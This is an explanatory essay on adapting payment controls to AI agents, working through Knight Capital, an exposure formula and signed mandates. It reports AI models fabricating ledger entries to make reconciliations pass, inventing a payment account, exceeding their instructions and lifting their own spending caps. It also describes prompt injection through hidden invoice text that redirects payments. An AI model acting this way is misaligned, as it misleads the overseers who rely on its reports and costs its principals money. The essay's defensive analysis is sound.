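# Financial internal controls when the actor runs at machine speed

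## The three controls and the human pace they assume

Internal controls are the procedures a company, bank or public body uses to keep its money and records in order. Three of the oldest govern payments. Under maker-checker, one party (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) must approve it before it takes effect. A velocity limit caps the number or total value of transactions in a given period, such as a day. Segregation of duties splits a process so that no one party can start, approve, record and conceal a transaction. Companies designed all three for human staff. They now also assign payments, bookkeeping and trading to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and take actions, such as paying an invoice, with little or no human input per action.

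The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government and writes its rules on internal control, which private companies may also use. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* defines internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives. The assurance is less than certain because people make mistakes, managers override the rules and employees collude. A preventive control stops a bad transaction before it happens, while a detective control finds it afterwards and is more or less valuable depending on how soon somebody corrects it. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and to strengthen and speed up detective controls where they can't put preventive ones in place.

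Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*15 USC 7262*) requires the management of US listed companies to accept responsibility in each annual report for controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether those controls were effective at year end. Many companies must also have an outside auditor attest to that assessment. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed to keep the attestation requirement only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The law professor George Georgiev (2026), in a comment letter opposing the plan in its current form, wrote that about 81% of domestic companies could then go without the attestation, a figure based on the companies the SEC had analysed. All of them would still have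 to provide management's own assessment, according to the accounting firm Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. So a finance chief who lets an AI agent post to the ledger would still have to vouch for the controls around it, quite possibly without an auditor's attestation.

### One invoice, from order to reconciliation

Take an invented company that makes water pumps. It needs 400 seals at $46 each, $18,400 in all, and it uses no AI.

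1. Order. A buyer raises a purchase order. The buyer's manager signs it too, because company policy asks for a second signature above $10,000.
2. Receipt. A warehouse clerk counts the seals and records that 400 arrived. The clerk handles the goods but can neither order them nor pay for them.
3. Entry. The supplier emails an invoice. A payables clerk, the maker, types it into the accounting system, which compares it with the order and the receipt.
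4. Approval. The payables supervisor, the checker, opens the invoice, looks at the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and approves it.
5. Payment. In the afternoon the treasurer sends the day's approved invoices to the bank as one batch. The bank refuses anything that would take the company's payments above $250,000 that day. This is the velocity limit.
6. Reconciliation. At the end of the month an accountant who had no part in the purchase compares the bank statement with the ledger.

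Everything up to the bank's refusal is preventive. The reconciliation is detective, and may come four weeks after the money has left.

Segregation of duties restricts who may do each step. GAO wants organisations to keep authority, custody and accounting apart, so here different people approve the purchase, handle the seals and keep the books. Suppose the payables clerk wants to steal $18,400 through a fake supplier. The clerk can enter the invoice but can't raise the order, record the delivery or approve the payment, and so must forge the missing documents or find a colleague who will help. GAO concedes that no division of duties can fully prevent collusion. A firm with too few people to divide the work has to design another control instead.

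### What the controls assume about people

"People are what make internal control work", according to the GAO standards. The sentence is about responsibility, but it is also true of the arithmetic. The invoice passes through these steps safely only if several things hold that nobody at the pump company ever wrote down:

- The checker has time to read. If the supervisor spends three minutes on each invoice, an eight-hour day has room for 160.
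- The maker produces few enough items to read. A clerk who types in 60 invoices a day gives the supervisor three hours of work. The clerk's typing speed sets that figure, and no policy mentions it.
- A day's payments take a day. The $250,000 limit caps the loss, and because the money leaves in an afternoon batch, somebody also has a morning in which to notice that something looks odd.
- A fraudster needs hours of work, and often an accomplice.
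- Settlement is slow enough to undo an error. If the clerk remembers at three o'clock having typed $184,000, the treasurer can still take the payment out of the four o'clock batch.

Decent evidence shows that people steal slowly. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that employees commit against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the company to pay a false or inflated invoice, ran for a median of 14 months and cost a median of $90,000, or about $6,400 a month. Frauds also took work to conceal. Across all types, 39% of cases involved made-up paper documents and 33% altered ones, and only 11% of perpetrators made no attempt at concealment.

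The perpetrator acted alone in 51% of the cases, with a median loss of $55,000. The median loss rose to $125,000 with two perpetrators and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can bypass controls that would stop one person, as the theory of segregation of duties predicts. Large schemes may also need more people. Since about half of the cases involved more than one perpetrator, the need for an accomplice slows fraud more than it prevents it.

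These numbers are biased because each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Small frauds are therefore under-represented, and undetected frauds are missing. The true median loss is probably lower and the median duration could well be longer.

Detection was also slow, with the median fraud lasting 12 months. The median was eight months for frauds found by account reconciliation and seven for those found by automated transaction monitoring. Tips were the most common source of discovery, at 43%, and more than half of them came from employees. Of the perpetrators, 84% showed at least one warning sign in their behaviour, most often living beyond their means. A company can survive detection this slow when the thief takes $6,400 a month, but eight months would be ruinous at a much higher rate of loss.

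56% of the organisations recovered none of their losses and 15% recovered everything. Those figures concern money that had mostly been gone for months, so they have little bearing on a typing error that someone catches the same afternoon. They do suggest that the time for getting money back is short, and that the wait for the afternoon batch is a large part of it. An instant payment reaches the other account in seconds and is usually final, so it removes most of that time, whoever sends it.

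### What a fast script breaks

A script is a program that applies one fixed rule over and over. At the pump company, the rule might be to pay any invoice whose supplier, quantity and price match an order and a receipt. Companies have run such programs for decades, and GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they leave less room for human error.

Speed alone undermines the first three assumptions. If the script prepares one invoice every five seconds, it prepares 5,760 in eight hours, and the company would need 36 supervisors to read them at three minutes each. With one supervisor, either the invoices wait or the supervisor approves them without reading them.

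The velocity limit fares better because it still caps the loss, but staff no longer have a morning to notice a problem before the limit is reached. If the script also sends payments straight to the bank, and a fault makes it pay the $18,400 invoice over and over, the bank lets 13 payments through and refuses the fourteenth. The script reaches the limit in only 65 seconds, and the company loses $239,200, more than two and a half times what the median billing fraud took in 14 months. Software faults of this kind predate the AI era. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in under an hour.

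Still, when the actor is a script, the company has a good way to repair maker-checker. The supervisor can't read 5,760 invoices but can read the rule the script follows. Someone other than the programmer reviews the rule, tests it on awkward cases, approves it and locks it, so the script will treat the same invoice the same way every time. Because rules seldom change, people can check them slowly and carefully again. When a script does go wrong, it tends to repeat the same error, so an investigator who finds one bad payment can usually find the rest.

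### What only an AI agent breaks

That repair requires a rule to read. An agent has instructions, but what it does with a given invoice depends on how a language model interprets the text it is given. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from COSO, the committee of accounting bodies behind the standard US framework for internal control, makes the same distinction. It contrasts bots that follow static logic with systems whose output is probabilistic, changes when a vendor updates the model, and can be manipulated through crafted prompts.

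Suppose the seals arrive in two deliveries, and the first invoice reads "250 pcs sealing kit, balance to follow". The script finds no match and puts the invoice in a queue for a person. An agent can work out that this is part of the order and pay for 250, which is the reason for using one. It will presumably be right most of the time, but on another day it might read "kit" as a different product, or pay for all 400, and give a sensible-sounding reason in either case. Testing an agent on a thousand old invoices yields an error rate, but the supervisor still can't predict what it will do with the next one, as they nearly could after approving a rule for the script.

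The fourth assumption, about hours and accomplices, is weakened most. Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI agent reads, such as an invoice, that the agent then follows as an instruction. A fraudster could add white text on a white background to the supplier's PDF, stating that the supplier has a new bank account and that the finance director has already approved the change. The script takes only the amount and the invoice number from their fixed places, but an agent reads the whole page and may act on the hidden text.

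Forged letters fool people too, but part of what changes with agents is that a fraudster can more easily get past both checks without an accomplice. At the pump company, the forged letter has to get past the clerk and then the supervisor, who have different habits and either of whom might telephone the supplier. If one agent enters the invoice and a second agent running on the same model approves it, both read the same PDF, and a line that fools the first has a good chance of fooling the second. Likewise, if both agents honestly misread "kit", the approval adds very little. This is correlated error, a mistake that maker and checker tend to make on the same item, so that the second check adds less than it seems to.

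Forging documents no longer takes hours either. A script can print a thousand copies of one fake invoice, but a simple search for duplicates will find them. With a language model, a fraudster can produce a matching invoice, delivery note and covering email in less than a minute, and a differently worded set a minute later. The signs that colleagues pick up on are also missing. Whoever planted the white text may never have entered the building, and the agent that paid the invoice has no personal spending for colleagues to notice.

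Some of the old protection doesn't depend on human pace. The bank refuses the fourteenth payment whether a tired clerk, a faulty script or a deceived agent sent it. If only the treasurer holds the credentials to release a batch, no wording on an invoice can give them to the agent, though it might lead to a batch that the treasurer releases without checking it properly. Each of the three controls seems to combine protection that works at any speed with protection that depends on people being slow. Anyone setting them for an AI agent has to work out which is which in each control.

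## Working out how much can be lost before anyone reacts

At the pump company, the bank's daily limit stopped a runaway script at $239,200. Without that limit, the loss would have depended on how long the script ran before somebody switched it off. Anyone about to give an AI agent access to money should estimate this loss first, and the estimate takes one line:

exposure = transactions per minute × average loss per bad transaction × reaction time in minutes

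Reaction time runs from the first bad transaction until the system stops. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and shutting the system down. Exposure is the most the company can lose in that time.

Suppose an agent pays 20 invoices a minute, averaging $4,000 each. It starts getting every payment wrong, perhaps because someone has overwritten the file of suppliers' bank details. A clerk notices and calls the supervisor, who gets the agent switched off 30 minutes after the first bad payment. The exposure is 20 × $4,000 × 30, or $2.4 million.

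That assumes the agent gets every payment wrong. If it gets one in ten wrong, the same half hour costs $240,000, but people will also take longer to notice. At $8,000 a minute, a fault that lasts an eight-hour day costs $3.84 million, more than the total failure. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2012), which draws on interviews with more than 30 people and firms in the business, describes the same problem in trading. One exchange said it could detect an out-of-control algorithm that moved prices a lot, but not one that slowly built up positions. So it's worth calculating the loss twice, once for a total failure that somebody spots quickly and once for a low error rate that nobody spots until the evening.

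The formula also fits fraud by employees, with time measured in months instead of minutes. The agent in the example loses in 68 seconds what the median billing fraud in the ACFE survey took in 14 months. Employee frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that ran for more than five years. Frauds by groups of three or more typically lasted as long as those by lone thieves, but did more damage because the groups took $27,000 a month rather than about $4,600.

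An enforced limit caps the loss, even if the formula gives a higher figure. With the pump company's $250,000 daily cap in place, the agent makes 62 payments, worth $248,000, and the bank refuses the next one about three minutes in. After that, the supervisor's reaction time doesn't affect the day's loss.

### Which factor to cut first

Halving any one of the three factors halves the exposure, to $1.2 million, so the choice of which to cut depends on what each cut costs. Halving all three reduces the exposure to $300,000.

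- Transactions per minute is usually the cheapest to change when the work is paying invoices. If 600 invoices arrive each day, the agent gets through them in 30 minutes at full speed and in an hour at half speed. No supplier on 30-day terms will notice. Even at two a minute the agent would finish in five hours, and the exposure would drop to $240,000.
- To reduce the average loss, the company can keep the agent away from large invoices. Somebody then has to handle those by hand, every day.
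- Reaction time is expensive to shorten with people, because someone has to be watching whenever the agent is working, nights included. An automatic stop takes effort to build but can act in seconds. If it cuts in after ten seconds, the agent has made three or four payments and the exposure is about $13,000. It only works for faults that a program can recognise, though.

A payables department should therefore probably start by slowing the agent down. Trading firms can do that much less because they compete on speed. In the Chicago Fed interviews, most firms that had built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to avoid delaying orders. At that speed, a firm has to rely on reacting quickly or on a limit that works without people, and Knight Capital had neither on 1 August 2012.

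### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a New Jersey broker and trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the fullest account of its failure. It is a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that took a customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the exchanges to fill it. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part. Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

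Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send orders without stopping.

On 27 July 2012 Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. The flag now triggered the new programme on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

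The first signs were e-mails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, while the router was handling pre-market orders. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened.

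Once trading began, 212 customer orders ran through the faulty code, and the router kept sending new orders for each of them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers already had their shares, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, covering more than 397 million shares.

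Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it didn't own them and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight's own figure was $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, and the firm took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position. Its revenue for the whole previous quarter was $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Little of the loss could be reversed, because the exchange undid some trades in only six companies' stocks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Bloomberg News reported that a $400 million rescue gave most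 of the company to a group of outside investors.

In terms of the formula, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost only about $115 on each. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single trade would have let nearly all of them through.

### Why watching did not help

Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up as the market opened. The exchange's chief executive said it contacted Knight within minutes of the opening bell, according to the reporters Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, who also found that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. Even so, it took more than half an hour for anyone to stop the trading. Noticing the problem seems to have taken only a few of the 45 minutes. People spent most of the reaction time working out what was wrong and trying to fix it.

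Knight's monitoring tool, PMON, was little help. According to the SEC, it sent no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure, so someone had to be watching it to notice a problem. It displayed positions but not the limits on them, which the viewer had to know from memory. When trading was heavy, which was when Knight most needed the tool, it fell behind and its reports became inaccurate. It also couldn't stop trading, because it recorded trades after they had happened and had no link to the program that sent the orders.

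The positions were also building up in an account where Knight temporarily held several kinds of trades, including those its systems couldn't match to a customer's order, so someone who saw the balance climbing couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from.

Stopping was a harder decision for Knight than for some other traders because it was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune (2012) pointed out that market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error. This was plainly a major error, so that obligation might explain a few minutes of hesitation but is a poor explanation for half an hour. Knight's lack of procedures for handling a serious incident probably mattered more. The SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Instead, they searched for the cause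 while the router kept trading and, according to Bloomberg News, looked through eight sets of software before they found it.

One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started on the new code's first day and reverting to the previous version is a standard response. But the previous version contained Power Peg, so orders arriving with the flag now triggered the fault on all eight servers instead of one.

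The SEC order doesn't give a time for this step. The exchange's trading volume, which Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported minute by minute, would fit a repair that backfired partway through, but doesn't prove it. Volume was 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above in the third, and peaked at 9:58 at six times the normal level. Knight wasn't the only firm to make things worse with a fix. Another firm told the Chicago Fed researchers that it had suffered two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug somebody introduced while correcting the code behind the first.

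Repairing a system while it is still running can increase the number of bad transactions per minute. If the system can be stopped, it is safer to stop it before looking for the cause.

### A limit reached in about a second

Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account where the positions were building up, meaning that shares bought and shares sold short both counted towards it. But Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could refuse an order. The market access rule, under which the SEC brought its case, requires brokers to have automatic limits on their overall exposure. Knight did know how to build automatic controls, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they hit a profit-and-loss limit.

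The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

This assumes that the positions built up evenly and all went through the one account. Trading volume rose towards 9:58, so the build-up was probably uneven and the limit would have taken somewhat longer to reach. If the router started at a tenth of its average pace, reaching the limit would have taken eight seconds.

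A person watching a screen could not reliably have limited Knight's loss to $2 million. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that in many areas of activity, the quickest a person can notice a cue and physically react is about one second. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a later study of very short price shocks, also concludes that staff have very little chance to intervene when a shock lasts only a few seconds.

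But a person could still have prevented most of the loss. Knight lost about seven cents on each dollar of its final positions. If someone had stopped the router after one minute, at the average pace, the positions would have been about $150 million and the loss perhaps $10 million. Knight had survived a loss of nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. If the $2 million limit had been enforced, the loss at the same rate would have been about $140,000. These figures are rough, because a small position is easier to sell than a huge one without moving the price. The router was too fast for people watching it to have kept the loss to thousands of dollars, but the gap between $10 million and $460 million came mostly from the time during which people already knew that something was wrong.

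The Chicago Fed listed controls that might have contained the loss, and each changes a part of the calculation. A cap on the number of orders in a given period lowers the transactions per minute. A kill switch, which halts a system's transactions at once, shortens the reaction time. Limits on the day's position or losses cap the total loss.

### The check nobody made

According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. This is maker-checker applied to an installation, where a colleague confirms that all eight servers match. The check might have taken a few minutes, at any point in the days before 1 August.

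As with the pump company's script, a slow human control over its settings could have protected this fast system. Knight had not required one for the router, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code.

Other slow controls besides the double-check might also have worked. Someone could have deleted Power Peg at any time after 2003, retested it in 2005, or read the e-mails. The SEC was writing with hindsight, and a tired colleague might have looked at only seven servers before signing off on all eight. Comparing the servers automatically would have been more reliable.

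Knight's earlier checks for weaknesses would not have found this one. In 2011, its compliance staff assessed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After the test-data loss in October, Knight made changes to prevent that mistake but didn't ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system. Anyone using the exposure formula has to ask that question, because they start by assuming that the system is getting everything wrong.

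### How far Knight is a guide to AI agents

Knight is a single case, famous because the loss was so large, so it can't show how often trading systems go out of control. The Chicago Fed interviews are slightly better evidence of that. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing brokers and all the exchanges interviewed had experienced at least one errant algorithm. The sample was small, but it suggests that such faults were common in 2012 and that most did far less damage than Knight's.

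Knight's router also contained no language model and followed its fixed rules exactly. The exposure formula still applies to AI agents, because the calculation doesn't depend on why a payment is wrong. The evidence about monitoring applies too, since a screen that shows no limits and can't stop anything will be no more useful to someone supervising an agent.

The double-check only partly works for agents. A second person can confirm that every copy of an agent has the same instructions, model version and spending permissions, which would catch a mistake like Knight's. But the check would not show how the agent will handle an oddly worded invoice.

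Errors by an agent may also be harder to notice. Knight's fault was visible in the trading volume of the whole exchange, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier looks much like a payment to the right one. It could therefore take days to react to an agent's error, even if someone is watching and has the authority to stop the agent. Knight also recovered about 93 cents on the dollar by unwinding its positions, while a company that pays a thief may recover nothing.

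An agent that pays 20 invoices a minute is more than 4,000 times slower than Knight's router. A person who stops it within two minutes limits the loss to $160,000. People can therefore still limit losses from a much slower agent, even though Knight is good evidence that they can't enforce a limit at the speed of stock trading.

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted AI agents were accessing US bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were racing to contain the risk. Knight could have checked its own servers, but a bank can't check the settings of an agent that a customer or another company runs. It can still control how much money leaves the account and how quickly.

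## Deciding what an AI agent may pay for on its own

A bank can cap how much money leaves an account, but the company that runs the agent has to decide which payments the agent may make without approval. The decision depends on what mistakes the agent tends to make, how much money each mistake moves, and how much of that money the company gets back.

### How agents go wrong with money

The simplest error is paying twice. Suppose the pump company's agent sends $18,400 to the seal supplier and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent has no record that the payment succeeded, so it tries again. Ordinary programs do this too, and Knight's router kept sending orders for a similar reason. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so the bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. An agent should take this reference from the invoice record.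 If it makes up its own, it may use a different one when it restarts the task, and the bank will treat the retry as a separate payment.

There is more evidence on misread documents and misfiled entries. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including classifying transactions, handling payables and reconciling bank accounts. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best model was 77.3% accurate. Grok won a later round, but no model scored above 85%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), so even the winner missed roughly one task in six. DualEntry has a commercial interest in concluding that general-purpose models need accounting software around them. An average over 101 workflows is also a poor guide to how often a model would misread the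 pump company's own invoices, since a model can be good at classifying transactions but poor at reconciling them.

An agent can also invent entries to make a check pass. Penrose Labs, an AI research team, built a test called AccountingBench from one year of a real business's financial data and measured how well popular models could close its books, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Penrose reported in 2025 that the strongest models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, stayed close to an accountant's figures for the first few months, but then their uncorrected errors accumulated. When the ledger no longer matched the bank balance, some models made up transactions to close the gap.

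Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Their behaviour still matters for designing controls, because reconciliation is the detective control that is supposed to catch what the other controls miss. If an agent's task is to make the ledger match the bank, and it can post entries to the ledger, it can complete the task without finding the mistake.

Anthropic saw a milder form of fabrication in Project Vend (2025), in which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and let staff talk it into discounts, which took persistence but no technical skill. The shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

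Thieves can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market in which agents acting for customers search for goods, negotiate with agents acting for businesses, and pay. Some businesses in the simulation planted instructions in what the customers' agents read. Under those attacks, GPT-4o sent all of its payments to the cheating business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack tested. Even so, using a better model may not solve the problem. In a 2026 test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten frontier models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A spending cap is therefore useful only if it is kept where the agent can't change it.

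Agents also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved, and this has happened outside the laboratory. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Preda, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four incidents with its agents in October 2026, including an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment.

### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

A far larger loss in the same month involved an AI tool in a different way. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance published its first findings on 3 November, and Muncaster (2026) described the sequence of events in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

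In September the attackers posed as an employer and interviewed a Binance software engineer. They got the engineer to download an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer. On 20 October they reached one of Binance's internal AI tools from that computer, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. One of those computers held a token, a digital key that let its holder install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials to install their own program, and ran the script that began the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP.

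So the AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. Binance's account doesn't describe it as able to sign a transaction or move any currency, and the attackers used stolen credentials and a script for the theft itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, called the victim's AI tool the only new element and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". A hijacked remote-support program might have worked just as well for the attackers.

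Anyone listing a company's AI tools that can make payments would probably have left this one out. The list should also cover tools that can reach the computers, files or credentials of people who make payments. Binance seems to have concluded something similar, since it later rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

The theft also shows how uneven recovery can be. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets, or 45%, but the hackers were still removing cryptocurrency nearly four hours after they started, according to Reuters' report in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all of the transfers.

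### Narrowing what the agent can pay

Suppose the pump company wants its agent to renew a design-software licence that costs $1,100 a year. If the agent has the company's credit card number, a mistake can cost up to the card's full credit limit. Companies have several ways to limit how much the agent can spend.

- A single-use virtual card is a card number that the issuer creates for one purchase, with a maximum amount, an expiry date and often a named seller. After the seller has charged it, the number stops working, so a second attempt to pay fails as well. Financial technology firms are now designing cards around different kinds of authority for AI agents, from one transaction to a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026).
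- With a list of permitted payees, the agent picks a supplier's name and the payment system fills in the account number. White text on an invoice that gives a new bank account then has no effect, because the agent has nowhere to enter the number. This only works if the agent can't edit the list. It also makes the list itself the thing to attack.
- A separate funding account holds only what the agent should need, perhaps one week's purchases. The agent can lose the balance and no more, provided the bank allows no overdraft and nobody has set the account to refill itself automatically.

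None of these would catch an invented ledger entry, because they all act on money leaving the company. They also record very little about what somebody wanted the agent to buy.

### One mandate, from instruction to payment

A mandate, which is a recorded, checkable statement of what a person has authorised an AI agent to buy or pay, fills that gap. Google published a standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The protocol relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document.

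In that version of the protocol, the licence renewal would go roughly like this if the manager who wants it won't be there when the agent buys it:

1. The engineering manager tells the agent to renew the licence in March, from the current supplier, for no more than $1,200.
2. Software turns the request into a structured record called an intent mandate, which gives the supplier, the product, the price ceiling and an expiry date. The manager reads it and signs it.
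3. In March the agent asks the supplier for an offer. The supplier returns a list of the exact items with a price of $1,100, and signs it.
4. The offer fits the signed conditions, so the agent accepts it on the manager's behalf. If the manager had been present, the protocol would have asked for a signature on this final list instead.
5. The agent passes the card issuer a payment mandate, which shows that an AI agent is making the purchase and that no person is present. The issuer can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the manager to confirm.
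6. If anyone disputes the purchase later, the signed records show what the manager authorised and what the supplier offered.

Text hidden in the supplier's web page might still mislead the agent at step 3. But that text can't raise the ceiling to $12,000, because the manager's signature would not match the altered mandate.

A signed instruction can still be a bad one. Suppose another seller offers similar software for $700. PYMNTS uses a case like this to show that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority. If the company approved a renewal with a named supplier, a cheaper quote from another seller falls outside that approval. A virtual card with a $1,200 limit and no named seller would allow the purchase. The company would save $400 but might end up with software that can't open any of its drawings. The mandate above catches this mistake because it names the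 supplier and the product.

If the manager had written only "design software, up to $1,200", the $700 purchase would also have satisfied the mandate. Someone would have to judge whether the manager meant the cheaper product, and if a language model made that judgment, the company would be relying on the same kind of interpretation it wanted to check. In Magentic Marketplace, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a seller's speed of reply 10 to 30 times as much weight as its quality. An agent with that habit could keep choosing poor products for years without exceeding its budget on any purchase.

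Conditions in a mandate are most useful when an ordinary program can check them, as it can with a supplier's number, a product code, a quantity or a date. A program like that can't check whether something is "good value" or "suitable for the job", so a purchase that depends on such a condition should go back to a person before the agent pays.

### The banks' refusal

Within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents shouldn't move their customers' money at all, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services could still read balances. Meta had launched Muse, a personal assistant, the month before, and Schwab was blocking it dozens of times a week.

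The banks gave control and liability as their reasons. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Citi said its policy protected customers' accounts and information. Bank of America said it would keep its restriction while it worked out who is ultimately liable for a payment an AI agent authorises. It also said a person should approve money leaving an account.

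A customer whose password is stolen and used to empty the account didn't authorise the payments. It is much less clear whether a customer who gave the password to an agent authorised a payment the agent made to the wrong person. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that the agent can't be held responsible under existing US law, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) describes consumers' legal protections as murky. Shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase depend on whether they used a credit or a debit card, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney said there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The providers would presumably disagree, and until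 the question is settled, a bank has good reason to fear that it will end up paying.

Payment firms think the tools for this already exist. Ryan Taylor of WEX argued in PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026) that programmable controls, such as those on virtual cards, could solve one of the hardest problems with AI agents. WEX sells virtual cards to businesses, so it would gain if companies agreed. The argument is still strong on access, because an agent with a card number limited to $1,200 can lose no more than that, while an agent with a bank login can reach everything in the account. It is weaker on liability, because the bank can see from a card payment how much the agent spent and with whom, but not what the customer had asked for. A signed mandate adds that information.

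Banks also have a lot of money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an AI assistant could automatically move a household's spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn at least $320 more a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that Albu described. Lenders themselves have raised this risk with regulators. The economist added that banks fund their lending with these cheap deposits, so a rapid outflow could affect more than their profits.

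The motives are hard to separate because the same restriction serves both. JPMorgan is building its own tool to sweep customers' idle cash, so it evidently doesn't object to software moving the money when the bank runs the software. That fits the deposit explanation better. In support of the liability explanation, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials believe the law on how customers authorise an agent may need clarifying. An agreement between banks and AI companies on who pays for mistakes would provide a better test. If liability was the main concern, banks should then start accepting payments that come with a verifiable mandate. If they still refuse, they were probably more concerned about deposits.

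The reported restrictions mostly concern consumers' accounts. A company can avoid much of the problem by having its agent prepare payments and its own treasury system release them. The agent then never needs a bank login. The company still bears the loss if the agent prepares the wrong payment, so it needs to grade the tasks first.

### Grading three tasks

A rough estimate of what each task costs in mistakes needs only three figures:

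expected loss per task = amount × error rate × share of a bad payment that the company won't recover

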